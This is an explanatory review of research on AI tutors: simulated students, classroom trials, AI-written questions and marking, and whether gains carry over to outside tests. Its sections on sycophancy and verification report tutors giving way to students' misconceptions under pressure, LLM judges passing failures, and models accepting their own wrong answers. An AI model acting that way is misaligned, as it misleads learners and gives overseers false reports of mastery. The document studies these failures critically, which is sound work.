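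The chatbots also got too many answers right and wrote too much. Real pupils averaged about four words a message. When a tutor asked them to enter an answer, one real pupil wrote "yes" and one simulated pupil wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." A tutor that trains with chatbots like these gets little practice with the mistakes and one-word replies it would meet in a classroom.

Macina and colleagues avoid some of this by using a weaker model as the simulated student and letting it make its own mistakes instead of asking it to act. The tutor therefore has to deal with real errors, but they are a language model's errors, and the researchers acknowledge that the model lacks a child's working memory, emotions and developing misconceptions. The student model also doesn't change during training, so the improvement that the tutor's reward counts as learning is the effect of having useful text in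 its context.

More recently, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained 60 simulators on the records of particular chess players, learners of English and maths students. The chess simulators predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. In maths the advantage was small, at 64% against 61%.

The paper's second measure was how often the simulator switched to the correct answer after reading a tutor's advice. In chess, the new simulator switched 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. The paper treats the higher rate as a point in the new simulator's favour, which is an odd way to judge realism. A language model wrote the chess advice, so there is no record of how the real players would have responded to it, and many people who have just blundered don't find the best move after one hint. A simulated student that follows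 nearly all advice is convenient for training a tutor, but it may make poor advice look effective.

Yang and colleagues then used a general version of the chess simulator to train a tutor, and competitive players rated the results without knowing which tutor was which:

| How the tutor was trained | Answers without a misleading error | Teaching (out of 5) | Fit to the student (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
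| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| The new simulator as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The paper attributes the improvement to the simulator. But the new tutor's reward also had two parts that the version trained with GPT-5.4 lacked: one penalised mistakes about the position on the board, and the other scored whether the explanation followed the intended teaching style. The two largest gains were in accuracy and fit to the student, which are roughly what those parts were meant to improve. Comparing the tutors with the same extra parts, or with none, would show how much a more realistic student helps. The raters judged the tutors' explanations, and nobody measured whether players who read them got better at chess.

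### Have real learners benefited?

Few studies have tested whether training a language-model tutor on a teaching score makes it teach better. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 papers published up to August 2026 and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, 10 measured how much people learned, and one tested transfer or delayed memory. Many of the papers were about components such as simulators, so not all of them should be expected to include a trial. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* is one success with real students, but it used reinforcement learning to choose exercises, so its exam results don't show whether training improves a tutor's explanations.

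*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the closest thing to a test with real pupils, a trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi ran in five British secondary schools. The trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. LearnLM is a language model that Google fine-tuned for teaching. When pupils got the first question in a unit wrong, they received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor, and the platform assigned each chat at random to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it, and approved about three-quarters without changes.

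Chats with LearnLM and with human tutors both helped pupils correct the original mistake much more often than hints did (93.0% and 91.2%, compared with 65.4%). On the first question of the next unit, which was on a new topic, pupils got 66.2% right after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on that question could plausibly be anything from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so it may not be real, but its advantage over hints is much more certain.

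These are good results for supervised AI tutoring, but they don't show that training on a teaching score caused them, because no pupils used the same model without its teaching-specific training. A developer could settle this by giving some pupils the model from before that training and others the trained version, then testing both groups on new problems a few weeks later.

The human checkers' corrections suggest that training with simulated students may not teach a tutor to pace a lesson well. The most common reason for an edit, at 44%, was to adjust the pace so that pupils didn't become exasperated. LearnLM would keep asking pupils to explain answers that were already right when they wanted to move on. A tutor trained only on whether a simulated student eventually solves the problem isn't rewarded for learning to notice this frustration.

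## Can one language model teach a topic, write the questions and mark the answers?

A good language model can do each of these jobs reasonably well. Giving all three to the same model adds a risk, because a mistake in the lesson can reappear in the answer key and the marking, so nothing contradicts it.

### Writing the questions

A useful test question separates students who know the material from those who don't. Examiners call this the question's discrimination. The simplest measure compares the best and worst scorers on the whole test. If 24 of the top 27 students and 12 of the bottom 27 get a question right, its discrimination is (24 − 12) / 27, or 0.44, which is very good. If 26 and 24 get it right, the figure is 0.07 and the question is nearly useless for telling students apart. A negative figure means the weaker students did better, often because the answer key is wrong or the wording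 is ambiguous.

AI-written questions did well in a large field study by Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote multiple-choice exams for 71 American college classes, using each class's own materials, and about 1,200 students took them. Another 20 classes, all in statistics, got questions that people had written for a standardised exam. Everyone had also taken the same short test at the start of term, which let the researchers put all the questions on one scale:

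$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here θ is the student's ability, in standard deviations above or below average. The difficulty β is the ability at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination α sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. The AI questions averaged −0.45 for difficulty and 1.3 for discrimination, and the human ones 0.35 and 1.2. With those averages, the formula gives:

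| Student's ability | Chance on an AI question | Chance on a human question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | 33% | 17% |
| Average | 64% | 40% |
| 1 SD above average | 87% | 69% |

The AI questions were easier but distinguished stronger students from weaker ones about as well. The comparison is rough because the classes weren't randomly assigned and most of the AI exams were in other subjects.

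Three smaller studies gave the same people both AI-written and human-written questions, and the AI questions did worse. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested 73 doctors in Singapore. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Damor, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 dental interns in India. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) tested 159 medical students in Australia, but its AI questions date from March 2024.

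| Study | Source of the AI questions | Answered correctly (AI, human) | Discrimination (AI, human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sze and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.1, edited by clinicians | 64%, 70% | 0.09, 0.18 |
| Damor and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, unedited | 84%, 72% (medians) | AI lower by 0.16 |
| Knight and colleagues | Microsoft Copilot, selected by an examiner | 66%, about 58% | 0.19, 0.29 |

The discrimination figures aren't comparable between rows, because the studies calculated them differently.

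These weaknesses were hard to see before students took the tests. Two outside experts found no errors in the Claude questions, and ten reviewers couldn't tell them from the faculty's. The Singapore doctors rated both kinds of question equally clear and relevant.

Much of the problem seems to be the wrong options. In five of the 30 Claude questions, but none of the faculty questions, fewer than 5% of students chose each wrong option. Weak options make guessing easier, which can inflate an estimate of a student's mastery.

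Other comparisons found no significant difference, including *From Model to Classroom* (2025) for Portuguese reading questions and *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* for medical questions. A systematic review, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, found only five studies that had measured discrimination and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. AI questions look usable but somewhat less reliable than those by a good human writer.

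A tutor has an advantage over most question writers because it has a record of the mistakes its students make. *Tell Me Who Your Students Are* (2025) reports that a language model could write valid wrong options when its instructions described what students misunderstood, although the study covered few questions.

### Marking the answers

Marking a multiple-choice question is trivial once it has a correct answer key. Short answers and essays need judgement, so researchers compare the model's marks with a human's. They often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement.

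Ferrer et al. (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, cite a kappa of 0.68 for GPT-4 grading short answers without training for the task. Results in real courses vary much more. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) describes a pilot with 191 students in which AI and human scores were not significantly correlated. It also describes other courses with structured rubrics, where the correlation was high.

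For longer work, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared human marks with those given by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best at all three, so a good result at one university was a poor predictor of the result at another.

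All three models' marks clustered towards the middle. On average, the models gave nearly 12 points too many to assignments that humans had marked below 50, and 12 too few to those marked 70 or above. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points.

We should expect some of that narrowing, because an unusually high human mark is partly luck and a second marker would tend to give a lower one. But disagreement between human markers can't easily explain all of it. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between pairs of human markers. If both markers spread their marks equally widely, a 10-point gap in the first marker's marks would become, on average, a gap of 4.7 to 9.3 points in the second's.

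Neither giving the models the university's full rubric nor telling them not to bunch their marks improved any model's marking, and the rubric made Gemini less accurate. A tutor that bunches its marks would be worst at recognising the students who most need help and those who are ready to move on.

Style also affects the marks. Corsi and colleagues found that the models gave more credit for complex sentences, which had no detectable effect on the human marks. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two open models marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing.

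Models also tend to favour machine-written text. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that language models rated their own feedback higher than human experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites similar results for essays. The preference may not be for a model's own work in particular, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models also favoured one another's writing, with no detectable extra preference for their own. A closed-loop tutor with this bias could give higher marks to a student who repeats its phrasing than to one who explains the idea in her own words. Students can also try to deceive an automated marker, so one that is accurate on honest work may become less accurate once the marks matter.

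Human markers are also an imperfect standard, and they are far less consistent than a model. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 assignments five times, the marks barely changed. A consistent bias is also easier to correct. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7, although stretching the marks to undo the bunching increased the error again. According to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), ten or fewer human-marked essays are often enough to detect a bias in marks for the simpler aspects of writing, but detecting one in judgements about meaning takes many more.

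For practice work, the speed of automated marking may well outweigh a small loss of accuracy. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) cites research in which people who took fully automated English tests valued the consistency but doubted that the software captured nuance.

### Judging understanding in conversation

A chatbot tutor also has to judge what a student understands during a conversation, and students sometimes push back. The SafeTutors benchmark (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, March 2026) tests how tutors respond when a student's messages invite bad teaching. It has 3,135 single messages and 2,820 conversations in maths, physics and chemistry, each targeting one of 11 kinds of harm. The conversations last five to eight turns and become steadily more manipulative. The researchers tested ten open models and GPT-5-mini,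 and three other language models voted on whether each response was harmful.

"Harm" here includes much more than false statements. In one example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A tutor that replies "No, x = 5" and shows all the working does harm by this definition, because it leaves the student nothing to work out.

Across all 11 categories, harm was 6 to 11 percentage points higher in conversations than in single messages, depending on the subject. The best-known result, a rise in "pedagogical failures" from 17.7% to 77.8%, covers only the category about students trusting the tutor too much, depending on it or becoming attached to it. False or misleading information fell from about 61% to 12%. The single messages and the conversations were different test items, so conversation length may not fully explain these changes.

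Another model judged whether the student's misconceptions shrank over each conversation, and even with the best tutors, they shrank only about a quarter of the time. But the benchmark used student messages written in advance, so a good explanation couldn't change what the student said next. The ten open models are also old. The results show that these tutors were easy to push into unhelpful behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary students.

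A more direct test of whether tutors accept wrong reasoning comes from Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student then presses it to agree. With 252 misconceptions, three kinds of pressure and three levels of confidence, each tutor faced 2,268 conversations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave way about 14% of the time, but to different kinds of pressure:

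| What the student does | GPT-5.2 gives way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the mistake with advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cites notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The same two models also judged the conversations, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-5.2 missed all 322 of its own failures and 200 of Claude's 210, so it was mostly a lenient judge rather than one that favoured itself.

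The 14% figure is probably too low. The researchers rechecked 98 conversations that both judges had passed and found that the tutor had given in to the student in ten of them. If that rate held for all the conversations that both judges passed, the true figure would be around 23%, though an estimate based on 98 conversations is imprecise. Even people find it hard to tell whether a tutor is gently correcting a student or politely giving in, and a tutor that gives in may go on to record that the student has understood.

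### The same mistake in all three jobs

Suppose a tutor's model treats a 20% rise and a 20% fall as cancelling out, so it teaches that a $50 coat costs $50 again after its price goes up by 20% and then down by 20%. The coat actually costs $48, because the 20% fall is taken from $60. The model then writes a question about a similar coat, with the same mistake in its answer key. The twelve-year-old who learned the lesson gets the mark, and the tutor raises its estimate of her mastery. A classmate who works out the true price loses the mark and has to repeat the lesson.

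Current models rarely slip on anything this familiar, but they do make mistakes in more obscure material. Suppose that a tutor teaches 5% of a course's points wrongly, and that the marker is also wrong about 5% of them. If the errors are independent, they coincide on 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of the course. If the errors are identical, they coincide on all 5%. For a course with 400 points, 20 of them taught wrongly, the possibilities are:

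| Share of the taught errors that the marker repeats | Share of the course taught wrongly and marked right | Points out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 1 |
| 30% | 1.5% | 6 |
| 60% | 3% | 12 |
| 100% (identical) | 5% | 20 |

Errors are also easier to find when the tutor and the marker make them independently. If the tutor teaches something false and the marker grades the question correctly, students who learned the lesson get it wrong, and the cluster of low scores gives someone a reason to check the lesson. But a marker that shares the tutor's error marks those students right, so their scores look like those from a successful lesson.

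The usual statistics for finding faulty questions don't help much. In an ordinary class, a wrong answer key often produces negative discrimination, meaning that strong students do worse on the question than weak ones, because the strongest students choose the right answer and lose the mark. If the tutor has taught everyone the error, its most attentive students will agree with the wrong key, so the question will have positive discrimination and look like a good one.

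A model that checks its own work may still miss its mistakes. In Isley and colleagues' study, o3-mini answered its own questions again and discarded any where the new answer differed from the key. This should catch occasional slips, but a mistake that the model makes every time would pass. The most direct evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. If a model accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers, for example, those ratios would mean it accepted 37% to 68% of its own.

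Human teachers can also teach a misconception, test students on it and mark answers that repeat it as correct. But a model's mistake can reach every student who uses the tutor, while a teacher's reaches only that teacher's classes, and next year's teacher may correct it.

### How much does a second model help?

A different company's model could mark the answers, but different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much this helps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different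 companies.

The 33% baseline is low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for the same ones too. Some of the agreement may also come from questions whose official answer is wrong. Neither point helps a tutor much, because a second marker needs to reject tempting wrong answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models would lower the vote's score even if the models didn't share errors.

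Corsi and colleagues found a similar pattern with essays. All three models marked too high or all three marked too low on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The human marks may explain part of this, since three accurate models would all seem to err in the same direction if the one human mark was wrong. The models also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. Agreement between models therefore doesn't prove that an AI tutor's marks are right.

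There is some encouraging evidence that different models often make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked other AI systems' work against a rubric, their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. GPT-5.4, for instance, tended to be too strict on coding tasks and to treat optional conditions as requirements. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reported that the findings of paired AI reviewers overlapped by 52% when both were the same model and by 37% to 46% when they were different models. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors in rubric scoring even between two different kinds of automated judge.

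These studies measured overlap in different ways, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Their results are consistent with the idea that a second model is good at catching errors specific to one model, such as applying a rubric too strictly, but worse at catching false beliefs that are common in the text both models were trained on. A second model is therefore a cheap and worthwhile check on a tutor's careless marking, but it protects much less against widespread misconceptions. To find those, someone who knows the subject still has to check a sample of the lessons and marks.

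## Do gains inside the system show up on tests made by others?

Gains inside the system usually show up on tests made by others, but they are smaller. In trials of older tutoring software, students scored much higher than conventionally taught classmates on tests written for the course or the trial, but only slightly higher on state exams and other published tests. At least one tutor, built for the American navy, is a striking exception.

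### Fifty evaluations, two kinds of test

*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 controlled evaluations of tutors that, like the Cognitive Tutor, help students during a problem as well as after it. The comparison groups had ordinary teaching. Some evaluations used local tests, developed for that course or study. Others used standardised tests, meaning district, state and national exams and commercially published tests.

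| Test used | Evaluations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 38 | 0.73 SD |
| Both | 3 | 0.45 SD |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 SD |

An effect of 0.73 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 77th, while 0.13 SD moves the same student to the 55th. Because of this gap, the overall average of about 0.61 SD depends heavily on the mix of tests. If there had been 38 standardised tests and nine local ones, with the same three averages, the overall average would have been about 0.26 SD.

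The mix of tests also explains a long disagreement about the Cognitive Tutor. Early reviews reported gains of around 1 SD, and later ones found little or none. Kulik and Fletcher point out that the early reviews relied entirely on local tests and the later ones entirely on standardised tests. In the 15 evaluations of the Cognitive Tutor they collected, the average effect was 0.76 SD on local tests and 0.12 SD on standardised ones.

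Even a local test is separate from the tutor's own marks, because the comparison group has to take it too. Kulik and Fletcher also left out scores collected during the tutoring and any test that reused questions from the lessons. Their figures don't cover mastery estimates or practice accuracy, so the gap between those measures and state exam scores could well be wider than 0.6 SD.

### Was it the test or the study?

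Nearly all the evaluations with standardised tests were also large studies of the Cognitive Tutor's algebra course in American schools, while many of those with local tests were small and took place in universities. Large studies tend to include many teachers who are new to the software. In the biggest one, which involved nearly 10,000 students a year in seven states, the effect on a standardised test was −0.06 SD the first time teachers used the tutor and 0.20 SD the second time.

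Subject and age don't seem to explain much of the gap. Among evaluations of school mathematics alone, the average was 0.72 SD in the seven with local tests and 0.10 SD in the eight with standardised ones.

The best check is to use both kinds of test in one study, because the students, teachers and software are then the same. In a study published in 1997, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues did this with an early version of the Cognitive Tutor in three Pittsburgh high schools. Albert Corbett later ran two such studies with younger pupils.

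| Study | Students | Effect on local test | Effect on standardised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koedinger and colleagues, grade 9 | 590 | 0.99 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Corbett, grade 7 | 50 | 0.71 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Corbett, grade 8 | 173 | 0.28 SD | 0.13 SD |

The gap averages 0.44 SD in these three studies, compared with 0.60 SD between studies. Differences between the studies may therefore explain some of the larger figure, but probably not most of it. There are only three studies, and only ten pupils used the tutor in one of them. Students also had to solve problems on the local tests, while the standardised questions were multiple-choice, so the tests differed in format as well as author.

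Other reviews differ on the size of the gap. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, cite a 2014 review that found almost no gap (0.41 SD against 0.42), although it included studies with weaker designs. They also cite a 2019 review of reading software in which effects were 0.73 SD larger on researchers' own tests than on standardised tests.

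Their own, stricter analysis covered 18 randomised experiments in American schools. The average effect was 0.27 SD overall, 0.20 SD on standardised tests and 0.48 SD on tests written by researchers, though the true value for the researchers' tests could be anywhere from −0.15 to 1.12. About four-fifths of the results came from standardised tests, and for that mix Kulik and Fletcher's figures would predict an average close to 0.27 SD. The match is partly luck, since half of the results came from a single reading program.

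An effect of 0.20 SD on a standardised test is a good result by the usual standards of education research. But Leite and colleagues also found that the effect was 0.46 SD when students took the test immediately after the program and 0.16 SD when they took it at the end of the school year. Researchers can test students as soon as the lessons finish, while state exams have fixed dates, so some of the gap between the two kinds of test may be due to forgetting.

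### Too close to the lessons, or too far away?

A local test can be over-aligned, meaning so close to the lessons that it favours the students who took them and is a poor measure of wider learning. A standardised test can instead leave out most of what the program taught.

Suppose a tutor teaches one type of percentage question very well. Its students get 90% of those questions right, compared with 50% for their classmates, and both groups get 50% on everything else. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the effect depends on how many questions of that type are on the test:

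| Questions of the taught type | Tutored students | Classmates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 20 | 60% | 50% | 0.5 SD |
| 1 out of 20 | 52% | 50% | 0.1 SD |

The students know the same things in both rows. If the taught type is "find 20% of a round number", in the tutor's own wording, the first test is over-aligned and 0.5 SD overstates the gain. If the taught type is planning the steps of an unfamiliar problem, which multiple-choice exams seldom test, the second test misses a valuable skill. The scores don't show which is the case, so someone has to read the questions.

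Kulik and Fletcher think the Cognitive Tutor taught problem solving, which the local tests measured, while the standardised tests mostly measured whether students could recognise a right answer. That is a fair account of the 1997 study, where the students also improved on the standardised test. Kulik and Fletcher sensibly recommend using both kinds of test. But in their conclusion they count evaluations that used only poorly aligned standardised tests among the "questionable comparisons", and call the evidence clear once such comparisons are left out. Leaving out those evaluations would remove much of the evidence from outside measures.

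The same gap appears across education research. In 2023, Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin analysed 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies of reading, science, mathematics and behaviour programs. They separated tests made by the program's developer or the study's researchers from tests made by people involved in neither, according to EdCentral. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports that, within the same study, effects were 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations larger on the tests made by developers or researchers. Neither the quality of the studies nor how faithfully schools had carried out the programs explained the difference.

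Gilbert and Soland used students' answers to individual questions to study why effects are larger on researchers' own tests. Their data covered 54 effects from 32 randomised trials of education programs, most of them unrelated to tutoring software. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on researchers' own tests. If a researcher's test contains a few questions that closely fit the program, the effect should vary widely between questions. It did vary more on researchers' tests, and accounting for this reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, about 15%.

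That leaves most of the gap unexplained, and over-alignment could still explain the rest. A test in which every question closely matched the lessons would give a large, even effect, and this method wouldn't detect the over-alignment. The comparison is also mostly between different trials, because few trials supplied answers from both kinds of test.

Researchers can write a test that favours their own students without meaning to, because they can't always predict which questions will do so. On one vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect for the word "settle" was more than 3 SD, even though the program had reportedly not taught that word directly. In another trial, removing a single question cut the overall effect by 40%.

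### The navy tutor that beat experienced technicians

The Digital Tutor was a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It trained new sailors to run and repair the navy's computer networks. The developers modelled it on people who were experts in both one-to-one tutoring and some area of information technology. They built the course in segments, testing each segment on learners and revising it until it worked well enough. Learners practised on the same kinds of system they would work with on ships, while the program tracked their work and helped them find a solution.

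Kulik and Fletcher include two evaluations of the Digital Tutor. In the first, 20 sailors took an eight-week version and 20 took a 17-week classroom course, and the average effect was 1.97 SD. In the second, 12 sailors took the full 16-week version and 12 took a 35-week classroom course, and the effect was 3.18 SD. If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of that size would put the average Digital Tutor graduate ahead of 99.9% of the classroom group.

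The tests were demanding. Both evaluations included a four-hour written test, a half-hour oral examination before a review board, and practical work. In the second evaluation, teams of three had to fix faults from actual requests for help. Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, also compared the graduates with 12 senior technicians, who had an average of 9.6 years' experience and had been picked for their superior performance. A positive number means that the Digital Tutor graduates did better:

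| Test | Against classroom graduates | Against senior technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 7.98 SD | 4.19 SD |
| Written test | 3.54 SD | 3.11 SD |
| Network design | 1.52 SD | 0.74 SD (not significant) |
| Oral examination | 0.89 SD | 1.07 SD |
| Security exercise | −0.03 SD (not significant) | −0.97 SD (not significant) |

The Digital Tutor teams averaged 132 on troubleshooting, compared with 70 for the senior technicians and 50 for the classroom graduates, according to figures published by the National Academies. The Digital Tutor teams also did less damage to the systems they were repairing and took fewer unnecessary steps.

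The estimate of nearly 8 SD is unreliable because each group had only four teams of three, and a standard deviation calculated from four scores is very imprecise. But chance can't plausibly explain differences this large, and the advantage was still about 1 SD on the oral examination, in which examiners questioned each person.

The comparison with the classroom course wasn't entirely even, because the Digital Tutor aimed for expert performance and introductory courses usually aim lower. A test of expert troubleshooting therefore suited the Digital Tutor better. Its developers also knew roughly what to expect, since the first evaluation had used similar written, oral and troubleshooting tests a year earlier. Kulik and Fletcher call the tests "third-party" but class them as local. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012) reports that DARPA paid for both the tutor and the assessment,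 and Fletcher also co-wrote the review of 50 evaluations.

These are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect, but they don't explain it away. Repairing networks was the senior technicians' job, so a test of it can hardly have been unfair to them. The developers hadn't found a suitable human tutor to model for the security part of the course, so they taught much of it by lecture. If the Digital Tutor group had just been more able sailors, or the examiners had favoured them, the group should have led in the security exercise too. It didn't, although with so few people this is only a hint.

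The Digital Tutor is good evidence that a tutor can have more than a small effect on tests set by other people. But its students trained full-time for 16 weeks, and the tests covered the work they were about to do. In schools, students typically use software for less than an hour a week per subject, and a state exam covers everything taught in the year.

### i-Ready

Most of the evaluations so far cover software from before 2015. There is less evidence from outside tests for current products whose maker supplies both the lessons and the test, and the results for i-Ready depend a lot on who counts as a user.

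The 46% larger gain in reading that Curriculum Associates reported in 2020 came from the company's Diagnostic test. That test is now called i-Ready Inform, according to the company's *Research and ESSA Evidence to Support i-Ready's Efficacy*. The 46% figure could be closer to 0.13 SD than it looks. If the comparison group gained 0.4 SD over the year, 46% more would be an extra 0.18 SD.

The company's figures for state tests are in that range. Curriculum Associates reports that, across 24 states and three school years, pupils who used i-Ready as recommended scored 0.14 to 0.24 SD higher than those who did not. So there is no sign in these figures of score inflation on the scale seen in Kentucky. But, as in the 2020 comparison, pupils who keep to the recommended schedule may differ from the rest in other ways.

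A third-party study of the mathematics lessons matched pupils on their starting scores. According to Curriculum Associates, the difference between users and non-users was positive but not statistically significant after one year and after two years. Pupils who used the lessons consistently for all three years, from grade three to grade five, finished 0.24 SD ahead of non-users. Those pupils are an even more select group, since they had to stay with the program as well as use it properly.

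Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates school programs against federal evidence standards, accepts one study of i-Ready in mathematics and one in reading. Both studies covered fifth graders in six Massachusetts districts and did not use random assignment. The effects were 0.23 SD in mathematics and 0.12 SD in reading.

The largest independent study found much smaller gains. In the National Education Policy Center's *The Digital Delusion*, the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath describes this 2026 study, in which a Georgia State University team followed pupils in grades one to nine of a large Georgia district for two years. Pupils who used i-Ready scored 0.04 SD (about 1.5 percentile points) higher in both reading and mathematics on MAP Growth, which is another company's adaptive test and not a state exam.

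Horvath is a critic of classroom software, and his verdict on the study, "changes nothing", is too strong for this kind of evidence. Only 41% of eligible pupils used i-Ready, and the researchers couldn't explain why the others didn't. The comparison would understate i-Ready's benefit if schools gave it mainly to struggling pupils, and overstate it if users got extra lesson time, as Horvath suggests they might have.

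The figures fall as the definition of a user gets looser, from 0.24 SD for three years of faithful use to 0.04 SD for the Georgia users. That could mean i-Ready works when pupils use it enough, or that the pupils who use it enough would have done well anyway. Random assignment could separate these explanations, but Curriculum Associates' summary of its evidence describes quasi-experimental, longitudinal and third-party studies and mentions no randomised trial. *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found substantially larger effects in studies that developers had carried out or commissioned than in independent ones.

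### Amira

Amira listens to children read aloud, corrects them, and measures how well they read. New Mexico requires schools to assess their youngest pupils with it three times a year, but after parents complained, the state began letting districts use another test, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*.

The maker's most striking claim is based on an outside test. Amira Learning's *North Dakota Efficacy Research* (2025) reports that North Dakota pupils who used Amira a lot improved about twice as fast on the state test as pupils who didn't use it. This is a correlation, with the same weakness as i-Ready's figures for recommended use, and "twice as fast", like i-Ready's 46%, isn't an effect size.

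A larger study of 79,084 pupils in Louisiana, which the state's education department commissioned from an outside firm, included every pupil assigned to the user group, however little they used Amira. By Amira Learning's own account, the effects were positive but "modest", and pupils used the program less than expected. What Works Clearinghouse's *Amira Learning® in Louisiana Public Schools* (2026), a review by the federal service that checks education research, rates the study as meeting its standards with reservations because pupils were not assigned at random.

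In Utah, the Evaluation and Training Institute (2023) compared Amira's users with pupils who had similar backgrounds and starting scores, again without random assignment. In every grade, at most 17% of the users reached 80% of the recommended use. A later paper from Amira Learning wrongly describes this evaluation as a randomised controlled trial.

A randomised trial supports Amira, but it tested an earlier program, Carnegie Mellon University's Reading Tutor. In two suburban schools, 178 struggling readers in grades one to four spent 20 to 25 minutes a day for seven months either using the Reading Tutor or reading silently. Evidence for ESSA reports that the tutored pupils did significantly better on the Woodcock Reading Mastery Test, a published test. The North Dakota Department of Public Instruction gives the effect as 0.64 SD.

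That is a large effect on a published test, and much better evidence than a growth figure from inside the program. But the trial was small, Carnegie Mellon researchers led it, and the comparison was with silent reading, which is easier to outperform than a teacher. The trial also can't show how well today's Amira works across a whole state, where many children hardly use it.

Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford University, told LA School Report that there is no "solid research showing that AI tutoring can work in the U.S. at scale". The company's leaders replied that earlier research supports their approach, and the article links that claim to Kulik and Fletcher's review. The review covers neither Amira nor the Reading Tutor, and it found an average effect of 0.13 SD on standardised tests.

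Boston University (2026) announced in March that its researchers would design and run a randomised trial of Amira. Amira Learning lists the trial as upcoming. It appears to be the first randomised trial of the current product. The trial would be most useful if the researchers measured reading with a test Amira doesn't supply and counted every child assigned to the program, including those who stopped using it.

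## How do students taught by AI do when the AI is taken away?

Some do worse than students who never had the AI, some do better, and many do about the same. Their scores while using the AI poorly predict how they will do without it.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is the change that lasts. In a 2015 review, Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork argued that performance is often a misleading sign of learning. Some conditions raise practice scores but leave people remembering less later, and others do the reverse.

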